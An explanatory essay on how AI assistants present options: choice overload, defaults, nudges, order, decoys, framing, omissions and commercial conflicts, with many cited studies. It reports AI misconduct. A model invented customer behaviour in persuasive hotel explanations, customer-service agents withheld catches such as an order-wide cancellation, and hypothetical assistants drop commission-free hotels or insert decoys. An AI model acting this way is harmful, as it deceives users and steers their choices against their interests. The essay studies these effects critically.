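How hard the options are to compare seems to matter more than how many there are. Two experiments in Scheibehenne and colleagues' collection kept the numbers the same and changed only the products. Choosing from 30 pencils instead of 6 produced a large overload effect (0.81) when the pencils differed in six ways, but an effect of −0.12 when they differed in only one. The results for MP3 players were similar. An assistant's options can be hard to compare when they take technical knowledge to understand. A small-business owner can choose among ten paint colours more easily than among four web-hosting plans that differ in bandwidth, storage, backup schedule and server location. The assistant should translate those differences into consequences, such as "may slow down if more than a few hundred people visit at once", and drop the ones that won't affect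 this business.

Not knowing what one wants has a similar effect. In one chocolate experiment, a set of 16 instead of 4 produced overload (0.72) in people without a clear idea of their ideal chocolate, but people who had one did better with the larger set (−0.36). A user who knows what kind of flat they want can skim twenty listings, while someone renting for the first time may need two or three that make the trade-offs obvious. However, the reference entry *Choice overload* cites research by Hadar and Sood suggesting that sellers should offer more choice where people feel ignorant, such as wine, and less where they feel knowledgeable, such as soft drinks. Perhaps newcomers learn what is available by seeing a wider range. If so, a first-time renter might benefit from seeing many flats before choosing, as long as the assistant doesn't ask them to pick from the whole set at once.

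The setting can also make a short list hard to choose from. In one experiment, offering 30 chocolates instead of 6 had an effect of 1.21 under time pressure and 0.08 without it, although only 21 people took part in each condition. Voice probably works like time pressure, because a listener can't glance back at the second option while hearing the fifth. *Less or More* (2025) tested AI recommendations on the screens of very small devices and found that explanations made people slower to choose, with unstructured text slowing them more than twice as much as structured text. A voice assistant should therefore mention perhaps two options, each with its main difference, and send the rest to the user's phone.

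Finally, some users don't want to decide. Someone who types "just find me somewhere decent for dinner" wants a restaurant, and even three good ones leave them with the choice they were trying to avoid, while someone collecting baby names may enjoy reading fifty. The evidence on this condition is less direct, because nearly all the experiments on people's goals measured whether they preferred to choose from a large or a small selection, and a preference for the small one doesn't prove the large one would have led to a worse choice.

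### Experiments with AI suggestions

Some people like long lists of options from an AI, but that doesn't mean they choose well from them. In the first two of five studies in *Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023), participants tended to respond positively to 60 recommendations. Their reactions to a large number of options also depended on whether a human or an AI had recommended them.

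The effort of reading many responses is hard to measure. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) compared people who saw one response from a language model with people who saw many, and found no significant difference in the mental effort they reported. The researchers doubt that reading many responses took no extra effort. They suspect that participants didn't read them all closely, and busy users might not either.

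Offering several suggestions can improve the result without saving time. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) tested a tool that suggests several replies to hateful comments online. Participants valued having a choice, and their peers gave the assisted replies higher average ratings on all five measures. Participants wrote no faster with the tool than without it, perhaps because they spent time comparing and revising the suggestions. The study compared the tool only with unassisted writing, so it can't show whether several suggestions help more than one.

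*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compared people writing with no AI assistant, one assistant and two. The ideas of people with one assistant were slightly more similar to each other than those of people who wrote alone (average similarity 0.748 against 0.735). Writers with two assistants were about as varied as those with none, but the difference between one assistant and two wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.065). One participant found getting suggestions from both "a bit distracting". In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025), readers expressed more negative feelings about several AI agents than about one, even though the instructions for giving feedback were identical. Each agent began by evaluating the reader's answer, so a reader with several agents got several evaluations, which sounds unpleasant even if the ideas are good.

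Some of these differences may come from how the tool organises the material. *LLMartini* (2025) describes a tool that sends a request to several language models, then helps the user compare and combine the responses. Users rated their workload at 40.6 out of 100 with the tool and 59.7 with the baseline. When the tool merged long responses, it sometimes left out details, and some users went back to check the originals.

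None of these experiments compared three suggestions with five while measuring time, quality and satisfaction together, so a developer who wants to know the best number for a particular product will have to test it.

### When to stop adding options

The assistant should add an option as long as the gain in the menu's value outweighs the extra effort of reading and comparing it. Every user makes that effort, including those the option doesn't help.

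Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that reading each hotel's description takes the user 2 points of effort and comparing each pair of hotels takes 1. Three hotels make three pairs, and five make ten.

| Hotels shown | Menu value | Cost of choosing | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2 | 58 |
| 2 | 78 | 5 | 73 |
| 3 | 88 | 9 | 79 |
| 4 | 91 | 14 | 77 |
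| 5 | 92 | 20 | 72 |

Three hotels are better than two because the third adds 10 points of menu value and carries a penalty of only 4. The fourth adds 3 points and carries a penalty of 5, so the assistant should stop at three. It doesn't need to check the fifth, because the added value shrinks with each hotel and the penalty grows. A list of five is slightly worse than a list of two, even though it includes the same two hotels.

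The best number of options depends on how the assistant presents them. If clear labels let the user see at a glance which hotel suits them, so that comparing pairs takes no effort, showing four hotels is best, with a value of 83. If the assistant reads the list aloud and everything takes three times as much effort, showing two hotels is worth 63 and showing three is worth 61. Always showing three would be slightly wrong in both cases, but it is a reasonable starting point for a developer without good estimates.

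### Ways to keep a menu short

An assistant with many good candidates can ask about one attribute before showing any of them. This works best for facts the user already knows and that eliminate much of the list, such as which part of Lisbon they need to be in. Suppose that asking this lets the assistant reach a menu value of 88 with two hotels instead of three. If we subtract 3 points for the question and 5 for showing two hotels, the result is 80, barely better than showing three hotels immediately. The question would help much more if the assistant otherwise needed ten hotels to cover the whole city. A question helps less when the user's answer depends on what is available, as a budget often does.

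An assistant can also show options in stages, such as three hotels first and more on request. The order of the stages seems to matter. *ChatGPT for Trip Planning* used five experiments to study the negative effect of having ChatGPT shorten its own initial list of travel recommendations, and it concluded in favour of people and ChatGPT narrowing the list together. People may reasonably wonder what was wrong with the options that were removed. The findings are a reason to start with a short list that the user can expand, or to let the user set the criterion for shortening a long one. The paper-reading study also suggests introducing perspectives gradually when the task is difficult.

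The assistant can also lead with one recommendation and list the others below it, so that a satisfied user reads only one description. In the Lisbon example, suppose the first hotel is the best choice for 60% of users. If everyone else looks at the other two hotels, the average effort of choosing falls from 9 to 4.8 while the menu value stays at 88, which leaves 83.2. But some of the remaining 40% will accept the first hotel without looking at the others. If fewer than five in six of them look, showing all three hotels together would have been better. That proportion is hard to reach because people tend to stick with whatever someone recommends. Leading with one option therefore suits cases where the recommendation is very likely to be right, or where the user has asked the assistant to choose.

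### When a language model does the choosing

Assistants also choose from lists. An assistant may have to compare hundreds of tickets to find three worth showing, and an agent with permission to buy may choose one without showing the user any. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models pick the one correct option as the list grows. The tasks included choosing the right diagnosis from medical records and finding the passage that answers a question.

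Accuracy fell on every task as the number of options grew. On the diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640. Three smaller models did much worse, and none exceeded about 9% with 640. Newer models will probably handle longer lists, since GPT-5.4 did far better than the smaller models, but we can't assume that a model that chooses well from five options will also choose well from several hundred.

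Longer lists also make prompts longer, so Lin and colleagues tested whether length alone affected accuracy by adding up to about 7,500 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text without adding options. Accuracy changed by between −8.5 and +7 points, much less than the 76-point drop for one small model between 5 and 160 diagnoses. As the list grew, the models' confidence in the right answer fell, while their confidence in the wrong ones stayed fairly stable.

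They also favoured options near the top of the list. With 160 diagnoses, the smaller models picked from the first fifth of the list between 46% and 81% of the time, although the right answers were spread evenly. If an airline's website lists 160 flights with the cheapest first, an agent with this bias could choose a cheap one even when the user cares more about arriving early.

Asking the models to reason step by step improved their accuracy but didn't stop the decline. Changing how they compared the options worked better. In one method, the model picked a winner from each of several small groups, then compared the winners in further rounds. In the other, it saw the list in several orders, and the researchers combined its answers. With 160 options, each method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, by about 20 percentage points on two tasks. Both take more computation. For 500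 flights in groups of ten, the first method needs 50 comparisons in the first round, five in the second and one in the third.

An assistant offering several options has to adapt the group method, because a single contest produces only one winner. If it picks the best flight overall in each group, it may eliminate the only early departure in the first round. It could instead run a separate contest for each thing the user might want, such as the cheapest acceptable flight, the earliest and the most flexible. It doesn't need a language model to compare prices or departure times, since ordinary software can sort 500 flights without favouring those at the top of the list.

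## How order, defaults and wording change what people pick

Once an assistant has chosen three tickets for the London flight, it has to put one first, decide whether to recommend one, and describe each in a few words. These decisions can steer users towards one ticket. Some of the effects are large and well documented, while others shrink or disappear when researchers test for them outside the original experiments.

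### Why people stick with defaults

A default is the option that takes effect unless the user picks another, or the one a menu preselects or marks as recommended. If the assistant writes, "I'll book the $90 ticket in ten minutes unless you tell me otherwise," that ticket is the default.

Keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as advice from whoever set it. Once they think of the default as theirs, switching becomes less attractive because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A user who already counts on paying $90 may see the early flight mainly as a loss of $50.

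The best-known evidence concerns organ donation. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people have to opt in to being donors with those where people are donors unless they opt out. Recorded consent averaged about 98% in the opt-out countries and 15% in the opt-in ones. Johnson and Goldstein also asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state, and let them change their donor status with one click. When the default was to be a donor, 82% consented, compared with 42% when the default was not to be one. With no default, 79% consented, so the opt-in default seems to have lowered consent more than the opt-out default raised it.

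In *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, Collins criticises popular accounts that present the country figures as the share of people willing to donate. In an opt-out country, the figure counts everyone who hasn't objected, including people who have never thought about it. The gap in actual donations is much smaller. Johnson and Goldstein put it at about 16% after adjusting for differences such as religion and medical infrastructure.

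Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, found that most studies reported higher rates of consent, donation or transplantation under opt-out organ donation policies. But many of those studies compared different countries. When Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed five countries before and after a switch to opt-out, they found no increase in donations from deceased donors. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, which could have been chance, while living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%. Their surveys and experiments suggest that some people thought the new policy had already solved the organ shortage.

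One reason for the weak results is that doctors often still ask the family, though the default may make families somewhat more likely to agree. According to *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (2026), Dutch families agreed in at most 48% of cases under opt-in. Under opt-out, they agreed in 60% of cases in 2021 and 56% in 2025.

If 90% of users accept a preselected ticket, a developer should treat that number as carefully as the consent figures, because it includes users who never looked at the other tickets. A default can also change the first click without changing what users do next. Steffel and colleagues describe an experiment with 4,005 British adults in which preselecting a visit to the donor registration site raised agreement by 53%, but fewer than 1% of all participants completed registration.

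### How large default effects are

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. The average effect was 0.68, on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share who took it by about 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely. Ten of the 58 showed no clear effect, and in two the default had the opposite effect.

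Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases. They also worked better when the design implied advice or made the default look like the status quo. The effort of switching made no clear difference, but few of the experiments made switching difficult, and the analysis relied on two coders' judgments of which mechanism each design involved.

A chat menu differs from a form in that the user may have to type a reply anyway, so a "recommended" label saves almost no effort, but it still implies advice. A chatbot can also make an option look like the existing arrangement by describing it that way. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had a chatbot present classic decision problems to 1,648 people. In one problem, participants chose between two colleges as an assistant professor, and some were told they already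 worked at one of them, so their options were to "remain" or "move". That wording affected choices about as much as a shift from 50% to 75%. The effect was larger in a problem about dividing a budget but didn't appear in one about investments.

Defaults probably sway users more when they are in a hurry. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), defaults had more influence when people had little time to decide, and little or none when they had longer.

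The flight example shows how much harm a bad default can do. Without a default, the three-ticket menu was worth 100 before subtracting the effort of choosing. Suppose the assistant preselects the $90 ticket, and 10 in every 100 users keep it although another would have suited them better. Each of those 10 gets a result worth −100 instead of 100, so the average falls by 20. That loss is twice the effort of reading the menu, which the preselection was presumably meant to save.

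### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one type of nudge, a technique that changes how people see their options without removing any or changing their prices. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results on nudges from 212 publications and reported an average effect size of 0.43.

Critics replied that the published studies were a biased sample. A small study has to find a large effect to be statistically significant, and journals prefer significant results, so small studies with weak results tend to stay unpublished. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) estimated that including the missing studies would lower the average effect to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also criticised the original analysis and reported a corrected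 average of about zero.

The correction reduced the average effect of nudges that give people information or reframe it from 0.25 to 0.00, with strong evidence against an average effect. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, including defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. Maier and colleagues call the evidence on this group undecided. The estimate was 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study.

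Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero average. The correction assumes that the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published effects are positive, so if the curve is centred near zero, many negative results must be missing. The same data would also fit a pattern in which most nudges do almost nothing, a few work well, and hardly any backfire. An analysis that doesn't need the bell curve gives a corrected average of 0.37, but it covers only the positive results, and a developer about to try a new nudge doesn't know in advance that its effect will be positive.

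The blog Data Colada argues that both the original and the corrected averages are meaningless because they mix studies that have little in common. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* points out that publication bias can also distort how much the effects appear to vary, so reading a few extreme studies can't settle the matter.

Looking at all the trials an organisation has run, published or not, avoids some of this problem. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who obtained the full records of two organisations that test nudges for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

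Those trials tested many kinds of nudge, so 1.4 points is not an estimate of the effect of defaults alone. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked default studies for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warn that their tests are unreliable when results vary this much. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) reports an average effect of 0.58 for defaults, but from only 14 results and with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults probably do work better than most nudges, but the 27-point average is still a poor forecast for any particular menu, and a developer who needs the number should measure it.

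### First and last place

On a screen, people usually start reading a list at the top and may stop when they find something good enough. The last item also has an advantage because it is fresh in the reader's mind and easy to find. Eran Dayan and Maya Bar-Hillel tested this in 2011 by rearranging a café's menu. Items were up to about twice as popular at the beginning or end of their category as they were in the middle.

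The order of a list affects experts' choices too. The US National Bureau of Economic Research sends a weekly email listing new economics papers in an order unrelated to their quality. Daniel Feenberg and colleagues reported in 2017 that the paper at the top was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited over the next two years.

People tend to favour the last option when they hear a list, since they can't look back at the earlier ones. In 2007, Allyson Holbrook and colleagues analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. They found that order effects mostly favoured the answer people heard last and were more common when the question was hard to follow.

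An assistant that lists the $90 ticket first on a phone screen therefore makes people slightly more likely to pick it, while one that reads the same list aloud may instead favor the $260 ticket at the end. A voice assistant with two options could mention them in one order and then reverse it: "The cheapest leaves at nine in the evening, and the earliest at seven in the morning. Would you like the earliest or the cheapest?" This remedy is a guess, but it adds only a few words.

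### Decoys and middle options

People also judge an option by comparing it with the other options. Suppose the assistant adds a fourth ticket that leaves at 7 a.m., costs $155 and has the same conditions as the $140 one. Nobody should buy it, but it may make the $140 ticket look like a bargain. Psychologists call an option a decoy when it is worse than one alternative in every way that matters but not clearly worse than the others.

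In a demonstration by Dan Ariely, 100 students chose between magazine subscriptions. An online subscription cost $59, and print and online together cost $125. When the list also offered print alone for $125, 84 students chose the combined subscription and nobody chose print alone. After Ariely removed the print-only offer, 32 chose the combined subscription.

Later studies suggest that decoys work only in certain conditions. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued in 2014 that the effect depends on describing every feature with a number, and that it usually vanishes when people can taste the drink or see a photo of the hotel room. A text menu of prices and departure times is close to the case in which decoys work. An assistant can include decoys by accident, because airline search results contain many tickets that are slightly worse than the ones next to them. The assistant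 should remove these tickets before writing the menu.

People tend to favor the middle option. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240, and the two were equally popular. When they added a third at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera, which was now the middle-priced one.

Whoever chooses the extremes of a menu therefore also decides which option is in the middle. On the London menu, the $140 ticket may attract people who don't want to get up at five, because its price looks like a sensible compromise. If the assistant replaced the $90 ticket with a $900 business-class seat, the $260 ticket would become the middle option. Choosing the middle is sometimes reasonable, since someone who knows nothing about cameras can treat the range as a hint about normal prices. An assistant can make the hint more reliable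 by stating the normal price, for example "Most economy tickets that day cost $90 to $160."

### Describing the same thing in different words

Framing means describing the same option in different words, which may change how attractive it seems. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 experiment, people chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. The other group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the first when told that 400 people would die under it. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to people avoiding risks when they think about gains and accepting them when they think about losses.

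The Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 2014 and found a framing effect about half the original size. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.31 across earlier studies of framing and risk, less than half their own figure for defaults.

Pilli and Nallur included a problem of this kind in their chatbot experiment. Some participants first answered simple yes-or-no questions, while others had to compare several artists' fees and ratings and remember the details. The framing effect was clear only after the harder conversation, where it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 83%. They conclude that a demanding conversation strengthens framing effects, but with only about 46 people in each group, the difference between the easy and hard conversations could be chance. Describing a restaurant's distance in minutes instead of miles had no clear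 effect after either conversation.

The wording of flight options can make one ticket seem like the default. "Pay $170 more and you can cancel" and "save $170 by giving up refunds" describe the same two tickets, but the first presents the cheaper ticket as normal and the second presents the flexible one as normal. The assistant can avoid both framings by listing each ticket's price and conditions. When it gives a probability, it can state both outcomes, as in "Nine in ten of these flights leave on time, and one in ten is late."

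### When a language model writes the descriptions

A language model can write a different sales pitch for every user and every option. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports two randomised studies of how much such text matters, one about instant coffee and one about hotels in Vienna, with 529 people in total. Participants first stated and ranked their preferences. A program then found four products that matched those preferences equally well, two of which had an environmental feature, such as recyclable packaging or a green certificate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for each product, and the researchers randomised the order.

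The four groups saw different explanations for the two greener products:

| What the explanation did | Example for a certified hotel | Share choosing a greener product |
|---|---|---|
| Left out the environmental feature | | 51% |
| Stated it plainly | "It is also recommended for its Green Key certification" | 54% |
| Described its benefits | "helping preserve the planet for generations to come" | 69% |
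| Described other customers | "Many guests booking in this area have also chosen this hotel" | 67% |

Two of the four products were greener, so people choosing at random would have picked a greener one half the time. Stating the feature plainly made no reliable difference. Compared with leaving the feature out, describing its benefits multiplied the odds of a greener choice by about 2.4, and describing other customers multiplied them by about 1.9. (The odds are the number of people who chose a greener product divided by the number who didn't.) The results were similar for coffee and hotels.

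The plain version is also a limited test of "recommended" labels. It labelled the greener products "recommended" and gave them a badge, but people chose them only slightly more than half the time. Perhaps a label has little influence when every option comes with its own reason to pick it. However, each group had only about 130 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, and a badge about packaging isn't the same as a "best choice for you" label.

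The wording had unusual influence because the researchers hid prices, brands and ratings, nobody spent any money, and the four products suited the participant equally well. A sentence about the planet would probably matter less if the prices differed by $170. But assistants often have to present options that are nearly tied, and then the description may determine which one people pick.

Participants in every group rated their satisfaction with their choice at about 5.8 or 5.9 out of 7, and those who read about benefits found the decision easier than those who read nothing about the environment. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would miss that the text had moved almost a fifth of users to a different product.

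The explanations about other customers have a more serious problem, because Claude seems to have invented the guests' behaviour. The researchers prompted it to describe what similar guests "actually did", but gave it only the user's preferences and the hotel's attributes. They checked the environmental claims against the product data, and nearly all passed, but that check didn't cover the claims about guests. A real booking assistant that wrote such a sentence without evidence would be deceiving its users. The effect of these explanations may also be less dependable than it looks here. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) found a surplus of positive results among the less precise studies of such messages in health.

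### The argument that no menu is neutral

An assistant offering tickets has to list one first and describe it in some way, so defenders of nudging are right that it can't avoid influencing the choice. People can still fairly criticise it for steering them. A doctor also has to choose words to describe an operation, and patients can object if the doctor chooses them to fill an empty slot in the schedule.

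Users would accept some ways of presenting options, but not others, if they knew what the assistant had done and why. Most people would be happy to hear, "I listed these by price." They would probably also accept, "I put the flexible ticket first because you changed your last two bookings." Few would accept, "I included a $900 seat so that $260 would look moderate." All three menus influence the user, but only the last depends on the user not knowing how it works. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* similarly lists disclosing the intent among the features that affect whether a default is legitimate.

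*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review, reports that nudges work about as well when people know about them, and that what matters more is whether the person already wanted the option. So a small notice saying "we may highlight some options" wouldn't excuse a menu that users would reject if they understood it. Explaining the influence is useful because it gives users something to object to.

The test is harder to apply to someone who had no preference before seeing the menu. If the assistant steers such a user to the flexible ticket, they may come to value flexibility and sincerely approve of the result. Their approval is weak evidence, because they might have approved of the early flight just as sincerely if steered to it. A fairer test is whether they would have accepted the way the tickets were presented before knowing which one it favoured. Listing the tickets by price or in random order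 passes easily.

### Presenting the menu and recommending an option

When the assistant recommends something, it should give the reason. If it says "I'd take the 7 a.m. flight because your calendar shows lunch in London at noon", the user can see what the advice depends on, and can ignore the advice if the lunch is off. With only the label "recommended", the user would have to trust the advice without being able to check the reason for it.

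The assistant should also describe every option on the same attributes. Halimeh and colleagues deliberately included a sentence about the environment only for the greener products in their menus. If emissions matter to a user choosing a flight, the assistant should list them for all three tickets and note any figure that is unknown.

When options have an informative order, such as cheapest or earliest first, the assistant should use it and tell the user which order it is. The assistant should shuffle options that have no such order, such as slogans or names for a dog. The option at the top still has an advantage with that user, but it won't always be the assistant's favourite. Shuffling also makes the record of users' choices more useful, because a slogan that users pick wherever it appears in the list is probably better.

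An assistant can preselect an option when the choice is easy to reverse, such as an aisle seat that the user can change later. For a non-refundable ticket, it should wait for the user to choose.

Recommending an option still helps when the assistant is right more often than the people who follow it would have been on their own. Suppose 100 small-business owners choose among three web-hosting plans, and 60 would pick the best plan for them without advice. If the assistant recommends one, 40 follow the recommendation without comparing plans, and the other 60 choose as before. If the recommendation is right 80% of the time, 32 of the followers and 36 of the others end up with the best plan, or 68 in total. If it is right only half the time, the total falls to 56, which is fewer than the 60 who would have picked the best plan without advice, so the assistant should not have recommended a plan.

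That condition is easy to meet when the options differ in technical ways that the user can't judge, or when the assistant knows a relevant fact. It is much harder to meet for a baby's name, or for whether a refund is worth $170 to someone who has never said. If the user asks for a recommendation anyway, the assistant can make it conditional: "If there's a real chance you'll cancel, take the flexible one." But if the assistant has seen the lunch in the calendar, listing the 9 p.m. flight alongside the others without comment would be unhelpful.

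## What the menu leaves out and whose interests it serves

Suppose that besides the three Friday tickets to London there was a $70 flight on Thursday evening, which the assistant left out because the user had said Friday. A user with a lunch in London on Friday might have preferred to arrive the night before, but they won't complain, because nothing on the menu shows that the flight existed. Leaving out an option steers people towards the ones that remain, whether or not anyone intended it. This is harder to resist than the effects of order and wording, because a careful user can read the list from the bottom up or ignore a "recommended" label, but can't consider a ticket they haven't seen.

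Choosing from the list also makes the result feel like the user's own. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some rounds, they secretly swapped the photographs and handed people the face they had just rejected. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they often explained why they had "chosen" the face they had turned down. People would probably defend a real choice just as easily, even if someone else had shortened the list first.

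A company can also profit from an omission without its assistant saying anything false. Suppose 100 people ask a travel site's assistant for a hotel in Lisbon. The site earns $10 for each booking at two of the hotels and nothing for bookings at a third. If the assistant lists all three, 40 people book the third hotel and the site earns $600. If the assistant leaves that hotel out and those 40 people book one of the others, the site earns $1,000. Everyone still chooses freely from an accurate list, but 40 people end up with a hotel they like less than the one left out.

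### Why options go missing

Sometimes the assistant leaves out an option it doesn't know about. Its search tool may cover only some airlines, or the assistant may never consider the train. A model can miss possible readings of a request in the same way.

A model can also have information about an option and still routinely leave it out. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, asked 348 people to pick films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, then had a language model pick the same number for each person. When the model had no information about the person, it chose far more popular titles than people chose for themselves, although nobody had paid for those titles to appear. A menu written by the model would probably favour popular titles too.

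Finally, a business may want the option gone, as with the Lisbon hotel that pays no commission.

A user who sees no budget airline on the menu can't tell whether the search tool skipped it, the model passed over it or the booking site buried it. The fix depends on the cause. A wider search can find options the tool missed, but it won't help if the site removes unprofitable hotels after the search.

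An assistant can alert the user to some omissions by describing how it made the list: "I checked 46 Friday flights on one booking site. I didn't look at Thursday or at trains." The user still can't see the $70 flight, but now knows where to look. The assistant can't mention a possibility that never occurred to it, but it can always describe where it searched and how it cut the list down.

### Catches that the agent doesn't mention

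A menu can include every option and still leave out the fact that would make someone reject one. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied this in customer-service agents. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the shop's system could only cancel whole orders. One agent explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. Another agent just asked the customer to confirm the reason for the cancellation. The customer did so without knowing that the rest of the order would be cancelled too.

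The researchers had the second agent write private notes before each step, expecting that this might help. The effect was inconsistent across five models and three settings (a shop, an airline and a phone assistant). With the notes, GPT-4.1, for example, did worse on the shop tasks and better on the airline ones. An agent can work something out in its notes and then fail to tell the customer.

To find out whether the missing information caused mistakes, Li and colleagues took 214 failed conversations from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both now old models, and matched each with a successful conversation about the same task. They looked at the last point where the customer could still affect the agent's first change to an order or booking. If the successful agent had shared information there that the failed one hadn't, they added it to the failed agent's message and let the conversation continue.

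Adding the missing information corrected the agent's first change in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% for just making the message longer. But the conversations succeeded about equally often, about 20% of the time with the added information and 19% with the padding. So the missing information caused some wrong actions, but most of these failures also had other causes.

A short instruction to share relevant facts before asking for a decision also helped. When the models wrote notes, it raised task completion from 52.3% to 57.6% for GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Without the notes, GPT-4o gained about three points and DeepSeek almost nothing.

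Of the five kinds of information that Li and colleagues tracked, the failed agents were least likely to leave out the available options. They more often failed to correct a customer's false belief or to mention a rule that limited what the customer could do. This suggests that an assistant should check each option for a catch before asking the user to pick. However, the study recorded only whether a message presented options at all, so an agent that listed three of four flights would presumably have passed. It therefore can't show how often agents shorten a list misleadingly.

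### OpenAI's rules on agendas and money

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced the principle that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. The October 2025 version of the Spec says the assistant must never steer the user in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". OpenAI says steering can include concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. Under a separate honesty rule, deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counts as lying by omission.

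These rules work well for the Lisbon hotel if the assistant leaves it out to earn a commission, but they don't cover blind spots well. A model that didn't generate the train as an option has no agenda and hasn't deliberately withheld anything, but the user still doesn't find out about the train.

The Spec also forbids the model from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI or other language model providers. In its example, a user on the free plan says money is tight and asks about upgrading. OpenAI wants the assistant to compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough. Telling this user they should definitely upgrade is a violation.

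Other businesses have more freedom. In another of OpenAI's examples, a store tells its assistant not to bring up competitors and to steer customers back to its own products, and the assistant complies. Few customers would feel deceived, since they know whose store it is and can shop elsewhere. The same instruction would be much worse in a general assistant, because people who ask one for "a good hotel in Lisbon" reasonably expect it to consider the whole city. For ChatGPT, OpenAI does warn against letting outside companies introduce omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. But that warning is in a passage about objectivity on contested questions, so it's unclear whether it covers a list of hotels.

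OpenAI has made separate promises about advertising, which it began testing in ChatGPT in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, ads don't influence the answers and are always clearly labeled. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes chief executive Sam Altman's pledge that OpenAI won't take money to influence an answer.

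Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, a sceptical commentary, points out that the coloured background of Google's ads eventually faded to white, and argues that advertising gives OpenAI something different to optimise for. Google's history is a good reason to keep checking whether OpenAI does the same, though it doesn't show that it will. An ad could also affect the user's choice without changing the answer, for example if a sponsored $400 ticket makes the $260 one look moderate.

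Purchase fees create a subtler conflict. In September 2025, OpenAI let people buy from some shops inside ChatGPT and charged those shops a fee for each sale. It said the shops' products got no preference in search results. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered checkout inside ChatGPT. Many users would want this ranking because the checkout lets them pay quickly, but the ranking also favours the shops that pay OpenAI.

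### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and their posts leaned towards that side, as did their opinions in a survey afterwards. In 2024, Tobias Werner and colleagues reported that a conversational assistant could also shift which products people preferred.

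In two later experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on several social issues, and that most participants didn't notice the bias. Telling participants about the bias, whether beforehand or afterwards, didn't reduce the shift.

Autocomplete isn't a menu, and participants were surveyed soon after writing, so the effects may fade. But the suggestions influenced them even though they could ignore every one, just as a user can reject every ticket. As with nudges, knowing about the influence didn't remove it, so a notice that "some results may favour our partners" would be weak protection, and putting the third hotel back on the list would be better.

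### Letting the agent choose

If an agent buys a ticket without offering options, the user sees no menu that could sway them. But the agent still has to choose from a menu, usually on a website that a business designed to sell things.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested language models on a game that psychologists had previously tried on people. Players chose among baskets of hidden prizes and could pay to look at some of the prizes first. When the game offered one basket as a default, people ended up with it 88% of the time, compared with 51% without the offer. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it essentially every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate.

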